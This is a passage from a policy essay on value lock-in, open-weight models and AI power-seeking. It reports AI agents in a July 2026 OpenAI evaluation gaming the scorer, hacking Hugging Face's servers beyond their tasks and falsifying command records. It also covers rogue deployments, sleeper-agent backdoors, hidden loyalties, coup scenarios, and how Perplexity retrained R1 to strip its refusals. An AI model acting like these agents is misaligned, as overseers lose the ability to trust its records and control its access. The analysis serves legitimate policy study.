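3. *Feedback.* Developers train the next models on text and ratings from people whom the earlier models influenced.
4. *Blocked revision.* Whoever chooses the models' values prevents others from changing them.

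The first three steps could happen without anyone intending them, and people could still reverse the result by training a different model, but the fourth step removes that option.

MacAskill describes an extreme version of the fourth step. A government that dominated the world could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of robot police and soldiers. It could store copies of the AGI's original weights in several places and reload them from time to time to check whether later versions had drifted. It could also ask the original model what the constitution meant, as American judges might ask James Madison if he were still alive.

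The economist Robin Hanson doubts that durable institutions keep their values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book on Overcoming Bias, he points out that cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change a great deal, and that old software decays. This is a good objection to predictions about the very distant future, but it is less reassuring about the next 50 years, which is long enough to matter for decisions about releasing models.

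MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition between value systems, so that humanity has time to reflect. Hanson also objects that such institutions could themselves cause lock-in. A government agency that stopped one company's values from dominating every chatbot would have much of the power it needed to impose its own values.

### Feedback between users and a model

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied the third step in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using a mathematical model in which one language model and *N* − 1 people estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes private measurements with random errors. The language model pools everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the language model. They become more confident and pass that confidence back to the language model, which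 counts the same evidence again.

Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the model's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching the truth is zero. The recycled evidence then grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything people learn later.

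For example, with 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21. After 50 trips around the loop, the group counts its earliest evidence about 14,000 times over. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the effect dies out.

These weights are harder to reach than they look, because a model with millions of users gives each user very little influence. If the model averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product reduces to λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the model more than they trust themselves, however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula leaves out forces such as fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without human data.

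Having more models protects people only if the models learn from different sources, as extending the formula to two models shows. Suppose the 100 people divide evenly between them, with both weights still at 0.11. If each model learns only from its own 50 users, the product falls to about 0.6 and the loop dies out. If both models learn from all 100 people, the product remains 1.21, the same as with one model.

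The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language by having GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions based on posts from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which only summarized the group's opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the group converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Copies of one model may also agree more easily than 100 real people would.

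Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics and religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates that could be studied. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

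Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. People may, for example, use a new version for different tasks. A narrower range of subjects also doesn't imply a narrower range of opinions, since a thousand people can all ask about abortion and disagree about it. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is entrenching values among real users.

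### Official content rules

Governments can also try to set a model's values directly. China requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values" and give true and reliable answers, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article adds that the political requirement tends to take priority when the two conflict.

The American government adopted a much narrower rule in July 2025. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be politically neutral tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

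| | Chinese rules | American order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer AI services to the public in China | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| What happens otherwise | The state can keep the service off the market | The agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model |
| What is outside the rule | Use of downloaded weights abroad | Sales to everyone else, and some national security systems |
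| Who can change the rule | The Chinese government | Any later president |

Companies can also comply with the American order without changing a model's outlook. A developer may build in an ideological judgement if users ask for it or can readily find out about it. Companies can be open about such judgements by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results, and agencies should avoid demanding the weights where practicable.

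The order itself takes sides on what counts as neutral. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI introduces into AI. Researchers and politicians disagree about how much either concept explains, and a model that left them out would favour one side of that disagreement. A later administration could write the opposite list and call it neutral too. Because the order is so easy to replace, it is far from locking in one set of values.

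A licensing authority could make the same principle much more powerful. A company that fails a purchasing rule loses one large customer, but without a licence it would lose all of them. In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary gave "alignment" with American interests as one reason for the return of Anthropic's Fable 5. If officials made approval depend on a phrase that vague, developers would have to guess which views it covered.

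Even strict rules may affect a model's general outlook less than its answers to sensitive questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys on morals and values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people from both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model to answer as a Chinese person, made only a small difference.

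Other research cited in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that Chinese models favour centralised government and Western ones favour liberal democracy. The two results are compatible, because a state can shape a model's answers about government without changing its answers about fairness or family. The censorship measured in Chinese models could also entrench a government's position without persuading anyone, if it kept people from learning that an alternative existed.

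### Retraining DeepSeek R1

Open release lets others retrain a model to remove official values that its developer trained into it. In early 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its political censorship. Experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and the company built a classifier to find questions about them. It collected 40,000 such questions, wrote factual answers with step-by-step reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned the model on them.

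Perplexity then tested both versions on about 1,000 questions. The original censored around 85 per cent of the sensitive ones, and the new version censored none. The new version's scores on four language and mathematics tests were almost the same as the original's, and the largest drop was from about 81 to 80 per cent. Perplexity named the model R1 1776 and published its weights, so others could revise it again.

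In an outside test, *R1dacted* (2025) gave Perplexity's version 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. It showed none of R1's censorship patterns, but two OpenAI models, which make mistakes too, rated only about 40 per cent of its answers as factually accurate. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but the company's own test measured whether the model avoided a question, not whether the answer was right.

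Other groups have removed R1's restrictions by editing the weights most associated with censorship, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). The paper concludes that the censorship was neither a superficial layer over a neutral model nor a permanent part of the model.

Training can also hide a political view without deleting it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that makes a model helpful and safe. The trained version gave politically neutral answers, but its internal calculations still contained the structure that separates partisan positions. Tam concludes that the training cut the link between this structure and the model's answers. If larger models work the same way, people with the weights may be able to restore a suppressed view fairly easily, whether it is an accurate account of the Tiananmen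 Square protests or party propaganda.

People who fine-tune a model can change its values by accident. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on eight datasets for everyday tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, significantly changed their scores on political questionnaires, even with methods that alter very few weights. A company that adapts a model to summarise insurance claims could therefore change the model's political leanings without noticing.

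All this makes it hard for a developer or a government to lock in the values of a published model. But a revised version weakens lock-in only if people use it, and most people take the model that comes with their phone or office software. DeepLearning.AI questioned how many developers will seek out a retrained version when the original is available. Perplexity also corrected R1 only on the topics its experts had thought of, so the rest of the model's outlook probably carried over.

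### Similar answers from different models

Supporters of open release, such as Yann LeCun, expect it to produce many different assistants. Many models now exist, but a large share are adapted from a few families such as Llama and Qwen. Even models from competing companies can give very similar answers.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, such as writing a slogan. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 open and closed models and generated 50 answers to each request from each model. They then used software to score how similar each pair of answers was, from near zero for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

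Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The average for DeepSeek's open-weight V3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o was 0.81, and the two used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from other models, but they could not establish the cause.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their reference, and such answers naturally have little in common. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. An average of 0.71 between two models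 may therefore reflect little more than the fact that both were answering the same request.

Some similarity remains after this correction. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 for similarity about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Nobody has measured how similar 50 people's answers would be, so it is unclear whether models' answers are less varied than those of the people who use them.

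The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues checked 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 open-weight models, and found that about 90 per cent used a river and only 3 per cent used weaving. They also found that time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example exaggerates the general problem. But it shows that 43 open-weight models can together produce very little variety by default.

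Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt, which anyone can do with an open or a closed model. But people have to know to ask for variety, and someone who gets one sensible answer may not look for another.

A shared metaphor is also weak evidence of shared moral values. Political tests give more direct evidence, and several studies reviewed in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that models lean the same way. In one, 96.3 per cent of the models scored in the libertarian-left quarter of a political questionnaire. Another found that neither a model's size nor its openness predicted its position. The scores depend on the questionnaire, but they give little support to the idea that publishing weights makes models more politically diverse.

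Open release therefore protects people mainly against the fourth step, blocked revision. It protects much less against the first three, because people can still converge on one model and developers can still train on the same data. Substantially different training data, such as the national archives that LeCun's Project Tapestry plans to use, would help more. A government could pay for such models without controlling anyone else's, as Switzerland has in effect done with its public model.

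### Values that should be hard to remove

The method that removed R1's censorship could just as easily remove a refusal to help with mass murder, so a supporter of government control can reasonably say that some values should be hard to change. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill accepts a version of this view, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". He writes that society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas, including certain forms of free speech, to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values.

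Wide agreement is not a good enough reason to entrench a set of values. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries, and MacAskill argues that its abolition may not have been inevitable. If developers in 1700 had trained an assistant on respectable European opinion, it would probably have defended the slave trade. MacAskill also worries that moral progress may depend on new generations forming their own views. People who can design their successors, including AI systems, could end that progress by building in the morality of the day.

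A better way to judge a value is by what it would prevent if it turned out to be wrong. A model that refuses to help make a nerve agent can still discuss whether states should have chemical weapons, so people remain free to change their minds. The refusal may inconvenience an honest toxicologist, who can usually get help from a colleague. Helping a murderer could kill thousands of people, which no later correction could undo.

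If every assistant treated one side of the euthanasia debate as correct, it would interfere with the discussion through which people might discover a mistake. Patients and doctors would hear fewer objections, and legislators might take the resulting agreement as proof that the law was right.

Governments should entrench limits only on actions, not on opinions, and only where the action would cause grave and irreversible harm to people who have not accepted the risk. The harm condition is needed because organising a peaceful protest is also an action, and one that Chinese models are especially likely to refuse to help with. The resulting list of limits is short, with biological and chemical weapons near the top.

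The list could grow. A government that can require refusals about nerve agents could add "extremism" next year and then decide that its critics are extremists. It would be safer if a legislature named the forbidden help precisely and published the list, and if courts could strike out additions that target a viewpoint. Any official rule on contested political answers should at least expire unless the legislature renews it. These limits would not satisfy Hanson, because a government that ignored its courts could still make the agency enforcing the short list enforce a longer one.

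A state can require hosted models to refuse help with dangerous biology while leaving their political answers alone. For published weights, filtering that biology out of the training text would last longer than training the model to refuse. Users could then change the model's politics as much as they liked, and it would still be little help in making a pandemic virus.

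## Power-seeking by AI systems and by the people who control them

Limits on what models may do are useful only if the models and the people in charge of them stay within their authority. An AI agent might gain access that nobody gave it, such as by using a stolen password to finish a task. A president or chief executive might use obedient AI systems to get around the limits of their office. Both are forms of power-seeking, but a measure that protects against one can make the other worse.

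### Why many goals favour power

According to the theory of AI power-seeking, a system may seek power even if power is not one of its final goals, because money, computing power, access and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. An agent told to recruit customers, for example, cannot recruit any after someone switches it off. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence because agents with different final goals converge on the same means.

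The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a detailed version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans to achieve objectives, and can work out what they would gain from more power over people. Carlsmith argues that if designers failed to give such a system exactly the objectives they intended, its plans would by default include gaining power in ways they did not intend.

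Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 per cent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
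4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Progress since 2021 has made the first step much more likely, but treating it as certain raises the original product only to about 8 per cent. The third and fifth steps matter more, because someone who expects developers to learn how to train well-behaved systems, or expects people to stop a misbehaving one in time, will get a much lower figure.

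A theorem supports one part of the argument. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues analysed an agent that moves through a finite set of states, each with its own reward. Suppose the agent can shut down now and stay off for ever, or keep running and later settle permanently in any one of *k* other states. If it cares only about where it ends up, it will shut down now only if "off" has the highest reward of the *k* + 1 final states. Now take any *k* + 1 different rewards and assign them to those states in every possible order. "Off" gets the highest reward in 1/(*k* + 1) of the orders, so the share in which the agent keeps running is

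*k*/(*k* + 1)

With three other final states, this is 75 per cent. With 99, it is 99 per cent.

The general theorem relies on symmetry instead of counting final states. Suppose one choice leaves open a copy of every option that another choice leaves open, plus others. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many arrangements of those rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. "Power" here means the ability to achieve many different goals, which need not involve controlling anybody.

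The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what state it is in and always follows the best possible plan, which no real model does. The shutdown result also requires the agent to care enough about the distant future, since an agent that wants a reward in the next minute may have no reason to stay on afterwards. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of perfect planning and found similar tendencies in many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing their goal can redirect their choices.

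The theorem's most important limitation is that it counts possible goals but doesn't show which ones training produces. Developers don't pick goals at random. They can reward a model for stopping when asked, and if the training works, it doesn't matter that most other goals would have favoured staying on. The theorem explains why a badly chosen goal could be dangerous, but only evidence from real systems can show how often training goes wrong.

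### The July 2026 break-in

Some of that evidence came by accident from an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skill. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the evaluation, intending each to work alone. Unnoticed faults in the evaluation made some tasks impossible. According to METR, agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents did so, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

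Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the codes that counted as correct answers. But they expected the scorer to check their records and reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they probably could have passed with those codes. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, gaining more and more access in the process. They reached the internet through a hacked cloud machine, broke into Hugging Face's servers to try to learn how the scorer worked, and got administrator access to the package store.

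About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they treated research into cheating as useful to everyone on the board.

Much of this fits the theory. Agents with different tasks converged on the same means, including passwords, access to other machines and control over their own records. Some also gained influence over other agents. One coordinator gave out about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active and appointed recruiters to find agents for risky experiments.

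Those experiments fit the theory less well, because the agents that volunteered often crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the others. An agent that valued its own survival above all else would not have done this. METR also found that the agents wanted to alter their records to fool the automated scorer, but saw no reasoning aimed at deceiving people. The incident therefore shows agents seeking power to get a better score, but doesn't show them trying to gain lasting control.

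The attempts to alter records are still a problem for human overseers, who rely on the same records. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied expressed an interest in tampering with them. About 7 per cent made a record show a different command from the one they had run. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out more extensive tampering that was harder to detect.

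METR's evidence has other gaps. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

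### Loss of control under each regime

The break-in happened inside a closed developer, so keeping weights private does not by itself keep agents under control. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. URIBurner's summary of that assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, says the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which AI systems run without permission. It also says the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against people trying to shut them down.

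A closed developer's main advantage is that it can investigate and stop its agents after something has gone wrong. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions and reasoning, and could give METR about 1,300 of them. A developer can stop agents running on machines it owns, and a government can order it to do so. In June, a government directive against Anthropic took two hosted models offline for everyone.

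Once a model's weights are published, there may be no overseer to notice a problem and no way to recall the model. An agent that tried to run copies of itself elsewhere would not have to steal the weights, because it could download them.

An AI agent would still need hardware to run a copy of itself. A single copy of a 500-gigabyte model such as Reflection AI's Beam would need at least seven Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. The agent would have to rent these chips or break into someone's servers, and either could attract attention. This obstacle shrinks as models become more efficient.

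People could also give an open-weight agent too much freedom. Suppose 10,000 organisations run agents on the same published model, and one in a thousand gives its agents broad access without monitoring them. Ten organisations would then be running unsupervised agents, which the developer could neither find nor switch off.

Each of those deployments would probably be small, though. OpenAI could start tens of thousands of agents at once, including some based on a highly persistent model that it used only internally, whereas an organisation with one rented server could not. Closed development puts the strongest agents in a few places, where an accident could be large but somebody has the power to stop it. Open release adds many more places, most of which would run fewer and weaker agents, possibly with nobody monitoring them.

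In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control out of their framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues give the reason that there is no substantial evidence that open release increases this risk more than closed release does, and they promise to add it to the framework if such evidence appears. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so this conclusion suits its business.

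The same framework also gives reasons for concern about open models. It warns that flaws in one open model, such as an ability to game monitoring, could spread into many products and make them fail together. It recommends more cautious safety thresholds for open-weight models because the developer has so little control after release.

The lack of evidence is less reassuring because researchers have not looked in the right places. METR could study the July incident because OpenAI had kept records and invited the investigators in. Someone who runs an open-weight agent at home may keep no records and has no reason to report that the agent exceeded its permissions.

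A direct comparison is missing. Researchers could give one model the same long tasks in two settings, first with the monitoring a good host would use and then as ordinary users typically run it. They could count how often the agents exceeded their permissions, how long people took to notice, and whether people could then stop the agents. A second experiment could fine-tune the model as users do, for example to remove its refusals, and test whether it became more likely to resist shutdown or hide its actions. Neither experiment would settle how much more capable models would behave, but both would provide better evidence about safety than a lack of reports does.

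Until then, how a model is trained seems to matter more than whether its weights are published. In Gray Swan's tests, cheating rates varied more among one company's closed models than among all the open-weight models. Government control could improve training and monitoring only if it covered the developer's internal work, as Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would. In July, an authority that examined models only when they were ready for release would have acted too late.

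### How a small group could seize power

The more reliably AI systems obey, the more useful they become to people who want power for themselves. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They begin by observing that the need for other people has constrained even dictators. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak an illegal order or quietly fail to carry it out. Advanced AI could make these soldiers and officials unnecessary.

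In the simplest case, a government replaces many soldiers and officials with AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better. The head of state then has the systems obey him or her personally, even when the orders conflict with the law. Once the systems do enough of the work, the remaining people can no longer stop an illegal order by refusing to help.

If an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 military units, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.8^20, or about 1 per cent. If copies of one AI model replace all the units and respond identically, the chance is 80 per cent. The real difference would be smaller, because soldiers watch what others do and so do not decide independently. But copies of one model are still much less likely than soldiers to disagree with one another.

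A leader may not be able to demand such obedience openly. The second danger is therefore a hidden loyalty, which an executive or a few engineers could train into a model that appears to serve its users. The model would behave normally in tests, and the company or the government would begin to rely on it. If it helped build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Eventually many systems, perhaps including military ones, could act together for the people who planted the loyalty.

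Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already demonstrated a crude form of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. It would be much harder to create a loyalty that survives in later models and that a model acts on when it recognises a political opportunity, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

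A group could also gain power by keeping the best AI to itself. A developer might use AI to speed up its research until it was far ahead of everyone else. Its leaders, or officials with power over the company, could then restrict the newest models to a small circle. They could set huge numbers of copies to work on political strategy, cyberattacks and new weapons, while their opponents had only older models and might not know how far behind they were. The group could also use its lead to plant hidden loyalties in the systems it supplied to others.

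These scenarios require abilities that AI had not shown by December 2026. A language model cannot physically occupy a parliament, and an army of robots would take years to build. OpenAI's agents pursued a score against their instructions in July, so anyone plotting a coup would also have reason to worry that AI systems may disobey them. Better control over AI protects the public from misbehaving models, but it also removes this obstacle for a would-be dictator, unless the models refuse illegal orders and the dictator cannot remove that refusal.

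### Whether open release is a check on power

Stanley (2025), a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues in *Open vs. Closed* that open research spreads scarce expertise and makes it less likely that one company or country will dominate AI and use it against ordinary people. Outsiders can also study open models for hidden bias or security traps, and build competitors if they find any.

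How much this helps depends on how a group tries to take power:

| Route to power | Effect of open release | Effect of government control |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal AI workforce | Small; a leader can train a published model to obey | A law can require AI to refuse illegal orders, but the leader may control the agency that enforces it |
| Hidden loyalties | Outsiders can test published models, but not a private version | Inspectors can examine private models and training records |
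| Exclusive access | Others may get similar models, usually months later | Officials can prevent a company from keeping a model secret, or reserve the best models for themselves |

Open release is most useful for preventing exclusive access, but even there it has a basic weakness, because it permits developers to publish their models without requiring them to. A group that wanted to keep a decisive advantage would not publish its model, and others would depend on a competitor to catch up and release a similar one. In December 2026 the strongest models were closed even though American developers were free to publish weights.

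A developer's lead over its competitors could also give it more power as AI research speeds up, even if the lead stays the same length. If AI ability doubles every six months by some measure, a developer with a five-month lead has AI about 1.8 times as capable as its nearest competitor's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI 32 times as capable. These rates are invented for illustration.

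Unequal access to computing power limits how widely power spreads, even when everyone has the same weights. Suppose a server with eight chips can run 50 agents at once. A company with 100,000 chips could run 625,000 agents, while a university with 100 could run 600. If both searched 100,000 programs for flaws and each search took one agent an hour, the company could finish in an hour, while the university would need about a week.

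Extra computing power is decisive for some kinds of work and irrelevant for others. A group trying to overwhelm many targets at once benefits from every extra chip, but a newspaper needs only one server and some good questions to check whether a published model favours a politician. Open weights are therefore more useful for exposing an attempt to gain power than for defeating one already under way. Once a leader commands enough soldiers or armed robots, access to a good model does little to help the opposition.

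Chips are also easier for governments to control than files, because only a few companies can make the best chips. A state could use this control to prevent any company from gathering too many, or to acquire the most itself. Publishing weights would not prevent a state from acquiring the most chips.

Government control over releases can also directly create exclusive access. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples based on the secret American framework of August 2026. The administration could name the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a "trusted partner" with early access to the best models before an election. It could also delay one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened, but the public would have trouble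 finding out if it had.

Without any government access, however, a company's chief executive could restrict a powerful model to a few loyal employees, and neither voters nor the military would know. An inspector could discover this and report it to people who do not answer to the president. Government control protects against coups only if the people who supervise the models do not all answer to the person most able to carry one out.

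### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, a closed developer, tried to limit what its own government could do with AI. It had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Department of Defense that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept such terms by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

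On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued.

The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, but would not let a supplier set limits beyond the law's. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court in May that trust was the main issue and that Anthropic might introduce "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That possibility is a serious concern for an army, which cannot easily renegotiate a contract during a battle. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it without declaring it a threat to national security.

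The government had used two separate laws against Anthropic, which led to two cases, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company, which made little sense if it truly feared sabotage.

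On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

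Both uses that Anthropic refused could make human cooperation less necessary. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might hold their fire, and an AI surveillance system could replace analysts who might object to watching their fellow citizens. A contract allowing every lawful use would leave decisions about these uses to whoever held office later, under laws that mostly predate such systems. There is no evidence that the Pentagon was planning anything like a coup, but a check on power has to constrain future leaders too.

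Anthropic could use its refusal as a check because it controlled the model. The department responded by finding other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open models, to put AI on its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and described working with open-source suppliers as a new effort for the department (DefenseScoop, 2026). The announcements gave no timeline for making the models available on those networks (Breaking Defense, 2026).

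*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) concludes that open weights can strengthen state control. A government that has the weights can use a model on its own terms, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The developer can forbid mass surveillance in the licence, but it cannot monitor use on a classified network, so it would have to learn of a violation some other way and then go to court. The government can also fine-tune the model to remove a trained refusal. Mali's government had already got around Anthropic's refusal by running its surveillance system on local models.

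A government's independence from its suppliers also has benefits. An army that relied on one closed model would be vulnerable to a hidden loyalty in that model, or to a chief executive who threatened to switch it off. With its own copies of several open models, it could test them, compare their answers and keep working if a company withdrew. Open weights protect an army from losing its model, as they do a hospital, whether or not the army is using the model well.

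Licensing would make it harder for a closed developer to refuse a military contract, because the government could also block the company's next product, and refusing might then cost far more than the contract was worth. The Commerce Department's June directive against Anthropic came three months after the Pentagon's designation. The Center for American Progress accepts that the directive may have been legitimate, but thinks the "bad blood" between the administration and the company gives people reason to doubt that it was.

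Even without licensing, one company's refusal had a limited effect. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" terms. A company's refusal can stop a government from using AI in a particular way only if every other supplier of a good enough model also refuses. Once the weights of such a model are public, the government no longer needs any supplier to agree.

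## Who should decide which uses are reliable and safe

In the dispute over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon, Anthropic and the courts each had some claim to decide how the model could be used. Similar disputes arise over ordinary uses, and it helps to separate reliability from safety. A use is reliable if the model does the job well enough for the people who depend on it. It is safe if it does not endanger anyone, including strangers. A hospital can check a few hundred summaries to see how accurately a model summarises its notes, but this won't show whether the same model would help someone make a nerve agent.

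### Knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for leaving decisions to the people closest to them. He was criticising central economic planning. A planner can collect statistics, but much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, as when a shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty. Prices let people benefit from what others know without being told it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less even if they never learn why the price rose.

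The argument applies well to reliability. A model that misses one allergy in a hundred might be acceptable in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription, but not in one where nobody does. Each hospital can find out how its own prescriptions are checked, which an official cannot know for thousands of hospitals.

This argument applies less well to safety, because a price reflects only what buyers and sellers care about. A company that picks a cheap model saves money, but the victim of an attack made with that model has no part in the purchase. Hayek accepted that competition cannot handle every such harm. *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) allows bans on certain poisonous substances and uses factory smoke as an example of harm to people other than the factory's owner. Knowledge of the most serious dangers is also less widely spread than knowledge of hospital notes. Intelligence agencies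 hold much of it, and most users could not recognise a critical step in making a weapon.

Companies know things that officials and users cannot easily see, such as how they trained a model and which versions they discarded. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. This argument applies to anyone who hosts an open-weight model as well as to closed developers.

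Officials could learn more from users. Farahany, in the newsletter *Thinking Freely*, describes a proposal for "adverse event reporting", under which a regulator would collect reports of harm, as the United States does for drugs. A hospital that noticed a model leaving out patients' allergies could then warn every other hospital. But reports arrive only after someone has been harmed, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic.

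### Incentives and accountability

Officials have a reason to refuse models too often. An official who approves a model that someone later uses in an attack can expect a public inquiry, but if the official refuses a safe model, the patients it would have helped may never learn of the refusal.

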